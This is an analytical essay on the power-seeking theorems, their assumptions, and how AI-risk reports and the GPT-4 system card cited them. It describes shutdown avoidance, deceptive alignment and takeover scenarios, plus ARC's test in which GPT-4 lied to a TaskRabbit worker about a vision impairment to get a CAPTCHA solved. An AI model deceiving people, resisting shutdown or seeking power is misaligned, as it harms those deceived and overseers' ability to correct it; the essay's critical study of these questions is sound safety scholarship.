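# The Power-Seeking Theorems in the Case for AI Risk: How They Were Used and How They Have Been Reassessed

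## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what argument were they meant to support?

Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, and several co-authors proved the power-seeking theorems between 2019 and 2022. The theorems are mathematical results about an artificial agent that pursues a goal in a simplified world. Under certain conditions on that world, staying switched on and keeping its options open is the agent's best strategy for most of the goals it could have.

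The main results are in two papers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) dealt with agents that pursue their goals perfectly. It went through several versions before appearing at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, the year usually cited. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many agents that fall well short of perfection. The theorems became widely known because they seemed to support, with a proof, an older informal argument that advanced AI systems with all sorts of goals would try to take power away from people.

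### The argument from power-seeking

The most careful statement of that argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about the world by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer real power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do.
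2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
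6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability and estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, singles out premises 3 and 4 because the usual defences of both appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Premise 4 relies on this claim directly, because if power helps with nearly any goal, then systems with bad goals will seek it. Premise 3 also relies on it, since a designer will struggle to find a useful goal that power would not help achieve.

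Instrumental convergence is the reason to expect a faulty AI system to seek power rather than just malfunction. Carlsmith's example of a simple malfunction is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town and neglects another. People could get hurt, but the system doesn't break into other computers to plan its deliveries better or resist the engineers who come to fix it.

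### Where the idea came from

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For instance, a goal-seeking system would try to model its own workings and improve itself. Omohundro was arguing against the view that an AI with a harmless goal must be harmless.

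The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He defined it roughly as the claim that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the simplest example, because an agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence. The agent also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future self with a different goal would no longer work for the present one. Bostrom thought "drive" was a poor word for this, since nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing one is useful for almost any plan a person in a modern society might have.

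Thorstad notes that Bostrom's definition combines two claims. The first is that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument from power-seeking also needs a third, stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A theorem could establish the first claim without supporting the other two.

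Carlsmith's own version is about how systems behave, and it covers only those that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. He claims only that it holds "in general and by default". He treats it as an empirical claim that could be false, because training might instil habits of thought that steer a system away from even considering plans to gain power. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them is good. Turner's group made a very similar notion precise, and Carlsmith cites an early version of their paper as a formal counterpart to his reasoning.

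As a small illustration, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in the arena, because whoever controlled those objects tended to win. The simulation was simple and looks designed to bring out tool use. Carlsmith also has a good answer to the common objection that most humans don't crave power. How much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Carlsmith still lists this part of the argument among the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

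### The dispute of 2019

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, of Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article in *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They wrote that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, which intelligence does not produce by itself. Well-known researchers argued in the comments under LeCun's post about the article, and a transcript is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

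Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with a toy example. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the same world has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred or a survival instinct. Russell said that nobody could answer this point because it was a simple mathematical observation.

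LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but he replied that the robot's interest in surviving ends once the coffee arrives. He said only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards, since people build cars with brakes. If safeguards failed, engineers could change the objective or set a second machine to stop the first. Zador argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, since they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to protect itself. He concluded that the situations in which killing everyone is the best plan must be vanishingly rare. Russell answered that he had specified the example, and that the plan was optimal within it. In response to LeCun's confidence in engineers, he pointed to Facebook itself, which had for years maximised clicks on a platform used by billions and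 then had to stop.

Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can handle objectives that don't match what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance that people can, but Russell was not.

Russell was right about his example, but one goal in a world built for the purpose is little evidence about agents in general. Zador's "vanishingly rare" was no better supported. In a *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complained that neither side had seen that the question was how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective. Turner and his co-authors set out to answer that question. In their introduction, they list LeCun and Zador's article among the sources for the view that the worry comes from imagining machines as people.

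Before Turner's 2021 model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), because they considered the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Some writers also count that work among the "power-seeking theorems". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, includes it alongside Turner's two papers and a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar. But most of the later theorems build on the 2021 model, and Turner's results are the ones people went on to cite in the debate about risk.

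### The model and the measure of power

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard setting for the theory of reinforcement learning (training that makes an action more likely when higher reward follows it). A Markov decision process has a finite list of states and a list of actions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen at one moment. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken.

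A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number whenever it is in that state. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away is worth a quarter of one now. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An *optimal policy* collects at least as much discounted reward as any other policy, and V\*(s, γ) is the total it collects starting from state s.

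The trick of the whole approach is to hold the world fixed and vary the goal. If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, as one school of philosophers has it, then the power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, before anyone knows what its goal will be. Turner and colleagues write this measure in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word:

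POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The E stands for an average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. Inside the brackets, V\*(s, γ) is the best total available for each reward function. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total back into a reward per step. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards would add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

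An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, when it leads on average to states with at least as much POWER. The definition compares actions, so it does not imply that the agent has a power-seeking character. It also does not require other agents, since an agent alone in a maze has POWER, and has more at a junction than in a dead end.

The measure also assumes that the agent acts optimally. As an appendix to the paper points out, this oddly implies that any given reader has the power to win the lottery, because some policy would have that reader pick the winning ticket. The paper also offers a variant that averages over the best policy the agent knows about, but the main theorems use the original.

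### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution always puts all the reward on the shutdown state, then that state has the highest POWER of any state, because an agent there is certain to get all the available reward. So no one can prove that, for every distribution, an agent has more POWER when it is running than when it is shut down. Turner and colleagues therefore prove statements about *most* reward functions, using "most" in a technical sense.

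A reward function assigns a number to each state, and shuffling which state gets which number in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. One state or action beats another "for most reward functions" if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first as favour the second. "Most" therefore means at least half, with ties allowed. The authors liken this to a vote in which each shuffled version has one ballot. They concede in a footnote that in practice people may be more likely to specify some of the shuffled versions than others, and much of the later criticism starts from this point.

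With that in place, the two main results of 2021 are these.

*States with more options have more POWER.* Suppose that swapping the labels within some pairs of states turns every course of events worth considering from state B into one available from state A. The futures open from A then "contain a copy" of those open from B, and A has at least as much POWER as B for most reward functions.

*Actions that preserve options tend to be optimal.* Suppose two actions lead into separate regions that the agent cannot reach in any other way, and the futures in the first region contain a copy of those in the second. Then, for most reward functions, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second.

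The proof works by swapping rewards. If a goal makes the smaller region the better choice, exchanging the reward of each state in that region with that of its counterpart in the larger region produces a goal that makes the larger region better. Swapping two different goals always produces two different goals, so at least as many goals favour the larger region as the smaller one.

Both results hold at any discount rate, but they require the two regions to match exactly, and the authors say such symmetries are hard to satisfy. They prove more about agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on where it ends up. If there are several states in which it could stay for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else.

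The conclusion about shutdown follows from this. Models usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, one that the agent can never leave. Because it is only one of many possible final states, optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of final situations within reach, so most reward functions on the game's states favour staying alive. These reward functions are arbitrary and ignore the score, and few of them resemble the game's actual goal.

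### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to shutdown, where it stays forever. The other leads to a room with three exits, each leading to a different permanent state (A, B or C). The agent earns nothing for passing through the room. The four permanent states, including shutdown, have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order.

There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers. A patient agent chooses the room whenever the best of A, B and C has a higher number than shutdown, so it chooses shutdown only when shutdown has the 10. There are then six ways to arrange the other three numbers, so the agent chooses shutdown in six of the 24 assignments and the room in the other 18.

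In this example, the swap exchanges shutdown's 10 with the reward at A, B or C. Each of the six assignments that favour shutdown therefore yields three that favour the room. The resulting assignments are all different, so they account for all 18 that favour the room.

The result on shutdown concerns agents that care about the long run, because the count depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. Going through the room takes one extra step, so the agent compares γ times the reward at the best exit with the reward at shutdown. With these numbers, any γ above 0.6 means that 18 of the 24 assignments favour the room and 6 favour shutdown. At γ = 0.5 the assignments split evenly, because an agent that can have 6 at once will not wait a step for 10. At γ = 0.2, 18 favour shutdown.

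To calculate POWER, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At shutdown the agent has no choice, so its reward averages 1/2 per step. In the room it can choose the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. The formula gives the same answers at every discount rate because V\* minus R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times the reward of the state where the agent settles, and the factor in front cancels the γ/(1 − γ).

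With nine exits instead of three, a patient agent would choose the room for 9 assignments out of 10, and POWER in the room would be 9/10. With 99 exits, both figures would be 99 percent. This growth is the source of the intuition that an agent in a rich world will hardly ever want to be switched off. But the 2021 theorems don't capture the growth, because they guarantee only "at least half". The authors left open whether many possible swaps yield a stronger tendency.

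Optimal agents don't necessarily seek POWER. The same paper gives a small environment where going north leads to more POWER than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, and very high values for a minority of goals can raise it. The paper therefore warns that care is needed in applying its results to paths, as opposed to destinations.

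### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Real AI systems are almost never optimal, so in 2022 Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker property, *retargetability*. A decision procedure has a parameter, such as a reward function, and each setting of the parameter determines how likely various outcomes are. When the outcomes are divided into a small set and a large set, the procedure is retargetable from the small set to the large one if some reshuffling of the parameter turns every setting that favours the small set into one that favours the large set.

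Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is retargetable in this sense, then at least as many settings favour the large set as the small. If n different reshufflings each retarget the procedure from the small set to the large one, and no two ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour the large set. This answers the question left open in 2021. The worked example has three such reshufflings, and the theorem's minimum ratio of 3 to 1 exactly matches the example's 18 to 6.

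They check the property for a range of procedures, some in *Pac-Man* and some in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game that is hard for AI because its rewards are sparse.

| Procedure | Retargetable to the larger set? |
|---|---|
| Picks the outcome with the highest utility | Yes |
| Picks an outcome at random and ignores its goal | Yes, trivially |
| Has a dial from 1 to 6 and picks death only at 1 | Yes |
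| Tries actions, learns their rewards, then repeats the one that looks best | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with good exploration | Yes, by a partly informal argument |
| Reinforcement learning that never finds its way out of the first room | No |
| Always does the same thing | No |

An appendix extends the result to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. For example, an agent that picked the worst outcome would also stay alive in Pac-Man under most settings.

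This is a large gain in generality, and the second row of the table suggests what makes it possible. A procedure that picks at random has no goal, yet it "tends to seek power" in the sense of the paper's title, because it lands in the larger set more often. The theorem compares the sizes of sets of outcomes and of settings. How much we can learn from that comparison about the systems that companies build is a separate question.

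The same mathematics can also predict opposite behaviour, depending on whether a procedure is retargetable over immediate actions or over final outcomes. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down the ladder at once, and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If the procedure is retargetable over immediate actions, most settings will make it choose one of the four actions other than "down", and the player will die. A procedure retargetable over final outcomes will climb down and live under most settings, because nearly all final outcomes lie beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind of retargetability as less worrying, but also less useful for getting tasks done.

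The reinforcement-learning case comes closest to how engineers make real systems. Suppose an agent is rewarded at the end of a game for each item it holds, with one value for a key and another for a sword. If it stays in the first room, it can get only the key, because the sword is further on. An agent that explores well enough to know about both items stays only when the key is worth more, and swapping the two values then makes it leave. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, could not find its way out of the first room under any such reward, so swapping the values could not retarget it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better and is probably much more retargetable.

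Turner and Tadepalli predict from this that better training methods will be easier to retarget, since people value methods that can train systems for many tasks, and that the systems they produce will therefore have stronger tendencies to seek power. They label the key steps as speculation, including that a highly capable trained system may pursue goals represented inside it and that different rewards in training would instil different goals. If both are true, they write, then for most reward functions advanced reinforcement learning will produce policies that tend to seek power.

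### What the authors left unproved

Both papers acknowledge limits to their results. In the first, Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. Real training rarely produces optimal policies. Many real tasks are also only partly visible to the agent, whereas in a Markov decision process it always knows exactly which state it is in. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to such cases, and the 2022 paper confirmed part of this by dropping the assumption that policies are optimal. It did not fully deal with hidden information, because Turner and Tadepalli could not see how to apply their theorem to partly observable worlds with infinitely many states.

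The most important passage for the argument from power-seeking is a conjecture in the discussion section of the 2021 paper. Extrapolating from its results, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". None of the theorems includes resources or other agents. They show that a very patient optimal agent, in a finite world where shutdown is one of several states it could stay in, does at least as well by avoiding shutdown for most reshufflings of its rewards. Extending this to a struggle over resources requires assuming that resources give the agent more options in the way the theorems require, and that leaving them to humans removes those options. Thorstad remarks that the paper offers no extended argument for the conjecture. The paper itself says that its authors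 do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

They also raise a doubt about their own result. With no other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of the theorems. But we do know that designers try to specify good reward functions. They reply only that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage the bad kind of power-seeking. This restates premise 3 of Carlsmith's argument, and the theorems give that premise no independent support.

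The second paper has a similar list. Its results give no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, and they don't apply if the AI's decisions are not retargetable. A footnote adds that capable systems need not end up with their reward function as their goal, which Turner later argued much more forcefully. Yet in the conclusion, Turner and Tadepalli write that once training becomes advanced enough, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world", qualified only by the words "our theory suggests".

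## How did AI companies and researchers cite the theorems when assessing risk?

In March 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 along with the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. One part of the report covers "risky emergent behaviors", dangerous abilities that may appear as models grow more powerful. OpenAI was particularly concerned about models that make and act on long-term plans, gather power and resources, or pursue goals that nobody has specified. It cited the power-seeking theorems as one reason for testing GPT-4 for such behaviour.

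OpenAI first wrote that the best plans for most possible objectives include steps to gain power, citing Omohundro and Bostrom. It then wrote more specifically that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents", citing three papers (references 70 to 72 in the card). Two are by Turner and his co-authors. The third is by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, and OpenAI dated it to the same month as the card. Krakovna and Kramár assumed that training leaves an agent with some goal that fits the rewards it received. Under further simplifying assumptions, they showed that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

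### What OpenAI's wording left out

The sentence in OpenAI's system card closely follows the abstract of the 2021 paper, in which Turner and colleagues wrote that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power "in these environments", meaning environments with certain symmetries. OpenAI left out that condition. It kept the words "optimal" and "most reward functions" but didn't explain them, so someone who read only the system card could not tell that "most" can mean as few as half, or that the result about shutdown applies to very patient agents.

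OpenAI's phrase "many types of agents" is harder to defend. Turner and Tadepalli had extended the result to agents that don't act optimally, including one that picks outcomes at random. But their 2022 theorem only covers which outcomes these agents tend to reach, while OpenAI's wording suggests that gaining power is a good strategy for many kinds of agent.

OpenAI was partly repeating a simplification that Turner had made. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the earlier result in the abstract of their 2022 paper as holding for most reward functions "in fully observable environments", and they don't mention symmetries either. They also warn that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, but the system card omits this warning.

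OpenAI also argued informally in a footnote that a system will fail at its goal if it doesn't survive long enough or can't get the minimum resources it needs, even if the goal doesn't mention survival or resources. This is true, but it only gives the system a reason to survive until the task is done and to gather what the task requires. LeCun had made much the same reply to Russell's coffee example.

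The same sentence of the card also mentions evidence that existing models can recognise power-seeking as a useful strategy. The reference appears to be a mistake, because it leads to a paper on using one language model to find harmful outputs from another. OpenAI probably meant *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper with the same lead author, Ethan Perez, which is also in the card's reference list.

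### The tests on GPT-4

OpenAI said it was therefore "particularly interested" in testing for power-seeking. It gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC focused on whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, which is one form of power-seeking.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether the program, if it ran on a rented cloud server and had a little money and access to a language model, could earn more, start further copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the server it was using.

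Another task was to get people to do simple jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual workers. GPT-4 messaged a worker to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

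ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing these things by itself. The evidence was preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the tasks and never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

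ARC's tests measured ability, whereas the theorems concern which actions serve most goals. A model could fail all of ARC's tasks even if power would help it achieve its goals, or pass them all and never try such things unless told to. GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker to complete a task ARC had set, which is evidence that the model could deceive a person to get something done but doesn't show that it sought power of its own accord.

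ARC's results therefore neither support nor undermine the theorems. Citing the theorems made the concern look more firmly established than it was, but OpenAI would have had good reason to run the tests even without them, because a person with bad intentions could instruct a capable model to copy itself and gather money.

### A footnote in Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith gave the theorems a much smaller role. His main argument is that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so an agent that plans in pursuit of a problematic objective will generally have some incentive to gain power, other things being equal. In a footnote, he cites the 2019 version of Turner's paper as "a formal version of a similar argument". He does not restate the result or make any claim about most reward functions, so he does not present the result without its conditions.

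Carlsmith's argument would be the same without the footnote citing the theorems. At the start of his report, he lists several ways he wants to depart from earlier writing on AI risk. One is to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The 2021 theorems are about agents of that kind.

His probabilities also suggest that he did not regard the matter as settled. He gave the first of his six premises 65 percent and the others 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming that the earlier premises hold. He therefore thought premise 3, that developers would find it much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, was more likely false than true. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

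Carlsmith later identified a weakness in how the report had used instrumental convergence. The report distinguishes two standards of safety. A system meets the stricter one if it would not seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible situation, and the looser one if it doesn't do so in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is about the stricter standard. It is roughly the claim that if a system would plan strategically for a bad objective in some possible situation, we should expect it to seek power in some possible situation. That situation may never arise, and only situations that do arise can lead to a catastrophe.

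Carlsmith still considers the original claim reasonable, but he wrote that predicting what a system will actually do requires a much broader assessment of how hard it is to control the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. His report has a section on these three things, and he thought he should have explained more clearly how it related to the claim about instrumental convergence.

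Those circumstances include what an AI system could lose by seeking power. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith suggests that the classic analyses depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily, in many ways. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failing. A system that might fail has to weigh its chance of success and what it would lose by failing against what it could get by cooperating. Whether seeking power is worthwhile then depends on the system and its situation.

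The example of the patient agent can illustrate this. The agent chooses between shutdown and a room with three exits, and these four outcomes have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. Suppose people now try to keep the agent out of the room, and if they catch it, it ends up in a fifth state where it gets nothing.

| Chance of reaching the room | Arrangements in which the agent tries | Arrangements in which it accepts shutdown |
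|---|---|---|
| Certain | 18 | 6 |
| 1 in 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 in 4 | 6 | 18 |

For instance, if shutdown is worth 6 and the best exit is worth 10, a 50% chance of reaching that exit is worth only 5, so the agent accepts shutdown. The theorems' guarantee does not cover this case, because it depends on shuffling the fifth state's reward along with the others, and here that reward is always 0. The people who oversee a real AI system have some influence over both its chance of success and how bad failure would be for it, but they may lose that influence if the system becomes far more capable than they are. Carlsmith still finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could take over with little risk of failure, especially if AI progress is very fast.

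### An argument from how companies train AI

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, tried to connect the older arguments about AI risk to modern training methods. Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper considers a future system that is as capable as people at a wide range of tasks. Developers first train it on large amounts of data and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the system's outputs and training makes outputs like the ones they prefer more likely.

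Their argument has three stages. First, such a system might learn to exploit its evaluators' mistakes. Second, it might acquire goals that conflict with what people want and that apply far beyond the situations in its training. Third, it would probably seek power to achieve those goals. They cite the theorems at the third stage, as "a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis".

Ngo and colleagues describe the result more carefully than OpenAI did. They include Turner's definition of power and write that optimal policies for random reward functions "statistically tend" to move to states with high power. They don't mention the symmetries, the patience that the shutdown result requires, or the 2021 paper's own counterexample, in which the path with less power is usually optimal. They add that later work extends the result to some non-optimal policies and, citing Krakovna and Kramár,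 to agents that learn goals.

But by this stage of their argument, the system's goals are no longer random, because Ngo and colleagues have already explained why training would make some goals much more likely than others. If evaluators reward answers on the basis of false beliefs, the system might learn to be convincing instead of truthful. It might also fixate on the feedback itself and aim for the highest number its supervisor records. Or it might pick up a goal that happened to correlate with reward during training.

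They illustrate this last possibility with a toy environment from Langosco and colleagues (2022). An agent received rewards for opening boxes, and it needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When the researchers tested it with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The agent collected keys, a very simple kind of resource, because doing so had been rewarded in training. This has little to do with what most goals would favour. Ngo and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen on a larger scale. Many real tasks require a system to acquire resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce this behaviour until it became a goal in itself. A system could then seek power even if the theorems were false.

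Two other parts of their argument also go beyond the theorems. One is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well in training because that serves its own long-term goals. Good scores make people more likely to trust and deploy the system, and make further training less likely to change its goals. Once good behaviour no longer benefited it, the system might seek power openly.

The other is an explanation of why an AI system's power would come at people's expense. With many kinds of power, such as military power, one side's gain is another's loss. People would also try to disable or correct a system with bad goals, which would give the system a reason to disempower them first. Turner and colleagues had left the corresponding claim as a conjecture. Ngo and colleagues support it with informal arguments about conflict between people and machines.

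Without the theorems, most of the paper's argument would remain, but the claim that many different goals give a system reason to seek power would lose its formal support. It would rest on a few experiments and on examples such as fetching coffee. Pan and colleagues found that language models trained to maximise their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. Perez and colleagues found that larger models, and models with more reinforcement learning, expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. A model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it would do, but these experiments did test trained systems.

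Ngo and colleagues did not think the theorems had settled how such systems would behave. In their conclusion, they propose that future work formally analyze learned goals in terms of Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability, and they warn that many of their own concepts are still abstract or informal.

### Making the case without the theorems

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has a section arguing that AI systems may seek power, but none of the paper's 147 references is to Turner's results. The section draws heavily on a shorter version of Carlsmith's report. Its other support comes from Russell's coffee example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment and the study of text-based games by Pan and colleagues.

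They also borrow an idea from the study of international relations. Even an agent that wants only to survive often has reason to seek power when others might attack it and it can't rely on anyone else for protection. This reasoning depends on rivals, which the theorems leave out.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a more modest claim than OpenAI did. They expect power-seeking to emerge "sometimes" unless developers deliberately work against it, and they call their premises plausible but not certain. One premise is that *some* imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people. That could be true even if most goals gave an agent no reason to do so, and a single very capable system might be enough to cause a disaster. Such a cautious claim gives little idea of how likely the disaster is. The theorems can't provide that likelihood, because they describe a proportion of reward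 functions, not of the systems that companies will build.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider which goals are dangerous rather than counting goals. A system with a simple, easily achieved goal might gain little from more control over its surroundings. They think the risk is greater when a system has an ambitious goal and little supervision. The paper recommends that AI systems not accept open-ended requests such as "make as much money as possible", at least until research has conclusively shown that this is safe.

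Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Turner, also co-wrote Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That paper cites research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and on controlling AI agents by resampling, which means having the model generate an action again when the original looks suspicious. Control methods like resampling limit the harm a system could do if it were working against the people in charge of it. To decide whether such a precaution is worthwhile, a developer needs to know how likely the system is to do this and how much damage it could cause, and the share of all possible reward functions that favour gaining power helps little with either.

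## How have government reports and public debate used them?

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 debate with Russell, LeCun and Zador, later led an international scientific assessment of AI risk. Countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support it in November 2023, and some 30 governments, the European Union and the United Nations nominated experts to advise its writers. The editions of May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 all have a section on loss of control, scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The first two editions use the power-seeking theorems and warn about their limits, while the third leaves out the mathematical argument.

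### The interim report of May 2024

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) discusses the mathematics in one paragraph and its limits in another. The first paragraph says that many idealised agents that pursue goals and plan well would hinder human attempts to interfere with them, and that many such agents could tend to "seek power" by accumulating resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding deactivation. For the second claim, the report cites six papers, including both of Turner's and the one by Krakovna and Kramár.

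Turner's theorems directly support only the part about deactivation. The accumulation of resources was a conjecture in the 2021 paper, and the theorems include no overseer whom an agent could obstruct. Three of the other papers are about a different problem, in which an agent tampers with the process that gives it reward.

The writers were cautious about applying this research to real systems. They noted that most of it assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have substantial influence over the goals their systems might acquire. They also cited the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) suggests that pursuing a random goal does not imply all of the behaviours on the list. They concluded that one mathematical finding and some early experiments supported the concern under more realistic conditions, "although weakly as of this writing".

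The mathematical finding comes from Krakovna and Kramár. The other support includes the paper by Ngo and colleagues, which cites Turner's theorems for its claim that a system with bad goals would seek power. A reader who counted the citations would therefore overestimate the amount of independent evidence.

This account is slightly wrong to describe the research as assuming that an AI system "is trained using a randomly chosen goal", because Turner's 2021 theorems don't involve training. They compare the best policies for different reward functions and don't consider how an agent might come to have one of those policies. Even if developers did pick goals at random, someone would still have to show that training produces agents that pursue them well.

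The rest of the section relies on observations of AI systems and on expert opinion. For example, language models adjusted their stated views to match their users', and some systems learned to create false beliefs in others because this helped them achieve a goal. The writers reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, but disagreement among experts about future systems. They also warned that opinion could not replace research.

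### The report of January 2025

The next edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, opens its section on loss of control with a box of key points. According to one of them, "ongoing empirical and mathematical research is gradually advancing these debates". The citations later in the section show which mathematics this means. The main reference is Krakovna and Kramár's 2023 paper, and the writers list four others as having closely related results:

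- Turner and colleagues (2021);
- Turner and Tadepalli (2022);
- a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on advanced agents that intervene in how they receive reward;
- *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

All five were at least a year old, and the only one the interim report had not cited for power-seeking was the oldest, from 2020. The mathematics on this question had hardly changed between the two editions, but the writers used it differently.

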